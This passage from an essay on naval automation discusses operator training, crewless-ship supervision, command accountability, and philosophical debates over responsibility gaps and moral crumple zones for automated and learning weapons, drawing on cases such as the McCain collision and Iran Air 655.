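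Bainbridge's preferred remedy was to let operators work the controls by hand for a short time in every shift. Ship's officers can do this easily in open water by switching off the automatic systems and plotting contacts, steering and taking a fix from the stars themselves. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching celestial navigation, partly because satellite signals may not be available in a war.

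Officers need simulators for practice that would be too dangerous at sea. A crude simulator can teach them how a system generally behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so instructors also have to teach general ways of diagnosing problems. Bainbridge observed that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. Such spending reduces the savings that shipowners have hoped for since the 1960s.

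Crewless ships make the problem harder. Under the international code of 2026, the people who supervise them from shore must be at least as well qualified as officers at sea. The first supervisors can be former watch officers, but if crewless ships become common, their successors will have fewer ships on which to learn.

### Who answers for the decision

Under United States Navy Regulations, the captain's responsibility for the ship is "absolute". A captain may delegate authority to subordinates, but remains responsible for how they use it. This responsibility covers failures the captain didn't cause, even those that happened while the captain was asleep. The rule gives one person with power over the whole ship a strong reason to find problems in any part of it.

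Holding the captain responsible works well for faults the captain can find and correct, such as a lookout's poor training, but less well for faults in software that the captain didn't choose and can't change. The captains who complained about NTDS in 1962 were not free to leave it switched off, yet they would have remained responsible for ships that depended on it.

The aftermath of the John S. McCain collision shows that people can be blamed for an accident even when they had little control over the design. The captain and the chief petty officer in charge of training sailors on the touchscreen steering both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Both men had made mistakes, including the captain's decision to rearrange the controls in heavy traffic, but the people who approved those controls had made mistakes too. In 2019 the Navy announced that it would return to physical throttles on its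 destroyers.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers used a flight simulator to test whether pilots supervise automation more carefully when they are held accountable for their performance. Pilots whom the researchers made accountable did not do significantly better. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. Their sense of responsibility may have been a cause of their care or a result of it, but in either case the threat of punishment seems a weak substitute for that sense.

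In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally blame an operator or manufacturer who knew what a machine would do and could have prevented it. Once a machine changes its own behaviour by learning, perhaps nobody can predict or control it well enough to deserve blame for what it does.

Robert Sparrow applied this idea to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. The designers may have warned that it could act unpredictably, the commander did not order the attack, and the machine can't be meaningfully punished. Sparrow thought that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for such deaths, and concluded that it would be wrong to use a weapon if nobody could be responsible for the deaths it caused.

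Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, was more worried that somebody would take the blame unfairly. She coined the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples was Air France 447. In the *Star Trek* story, Kirk is in the same position when Commodore Wesley blames him for an attack by a computer he can't switch off.

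Elish's argument is a reason to be suspicious of some supervisors' jobs. In the example with invented numbers, adding a supervisor nearly triples the errors, yet a navy might still keep the supervisor because it wants a person to blame. Wanting someone to blame is a bad reason to assign an officer who has neither the time nor the information to correct the machine.

Jovchevski and colleagues make a similar distinction when discussing Lavender, a program that reportedly proposed human targets to the Israeli military during the war in Gaza. They cite reports that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds approving a target. If the analysts had no reasonable chance to check, the philosophers would call this wrongful use of the system and would not attribute the resulting deaths to automation bias. This view moves attention from the analyst to whoever set the pace of work.

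Sparrow's case for a gap depends on looking mainly at the moment of the attack. Before then, people chose the machine's objective, decided how to test it, accepted the results and sent it to sea. Perhaps none of them foresaw the particular mistake, but they can still answer for a poor test or for approving a weapon they knew to be unpredictable. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that a system is under human control only if its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

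Sparrow had anticipated part of this reply. He thought that blaming a commander for accepting the risk becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more independent. His point has some merit for a captain who must sail with whatever equipment the navy supplies, but much less for the officials who approved the equipment, since they could have refused.

Hundreds of people may each have a small part in those decisions, which makes it hard in practice to say who is responsible. The US requirement that senior officials approve autonomous weapons helps, because it identifies who approved them. But it exempts the automatic defences of crewed ships, which are the systems most likely to fire without a person's order.

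The law can also prevent victims from holding designers to account. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In 1992 a federal appeals court rejected the case, ruling that the law did not allow such claims against the government or its contractors over combat in wartime. The United States later agreed to pay the families $61.8 million without admitting liability. Aegis was not a learning machine, so this gap in responsibility came from the law, not the technology. A legislature could narrow it, for example by paying victims from a public fund without requiring proof of fault, but that would not establish who had made the mistake.

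Establishing that requires records. Investigators could show that Aegis had tracked Flight 655 correctly, and that the crew had misread or ignored its data, because the ship had recorded the data. With a learning system, they would also need the exact version of the program that was running, so that they could rerun it on the same inputs and see how small changes affected its answer. If the supplier has replaced that version and nobody has kept a copy, investigators may be able to question the captain but not test the program.
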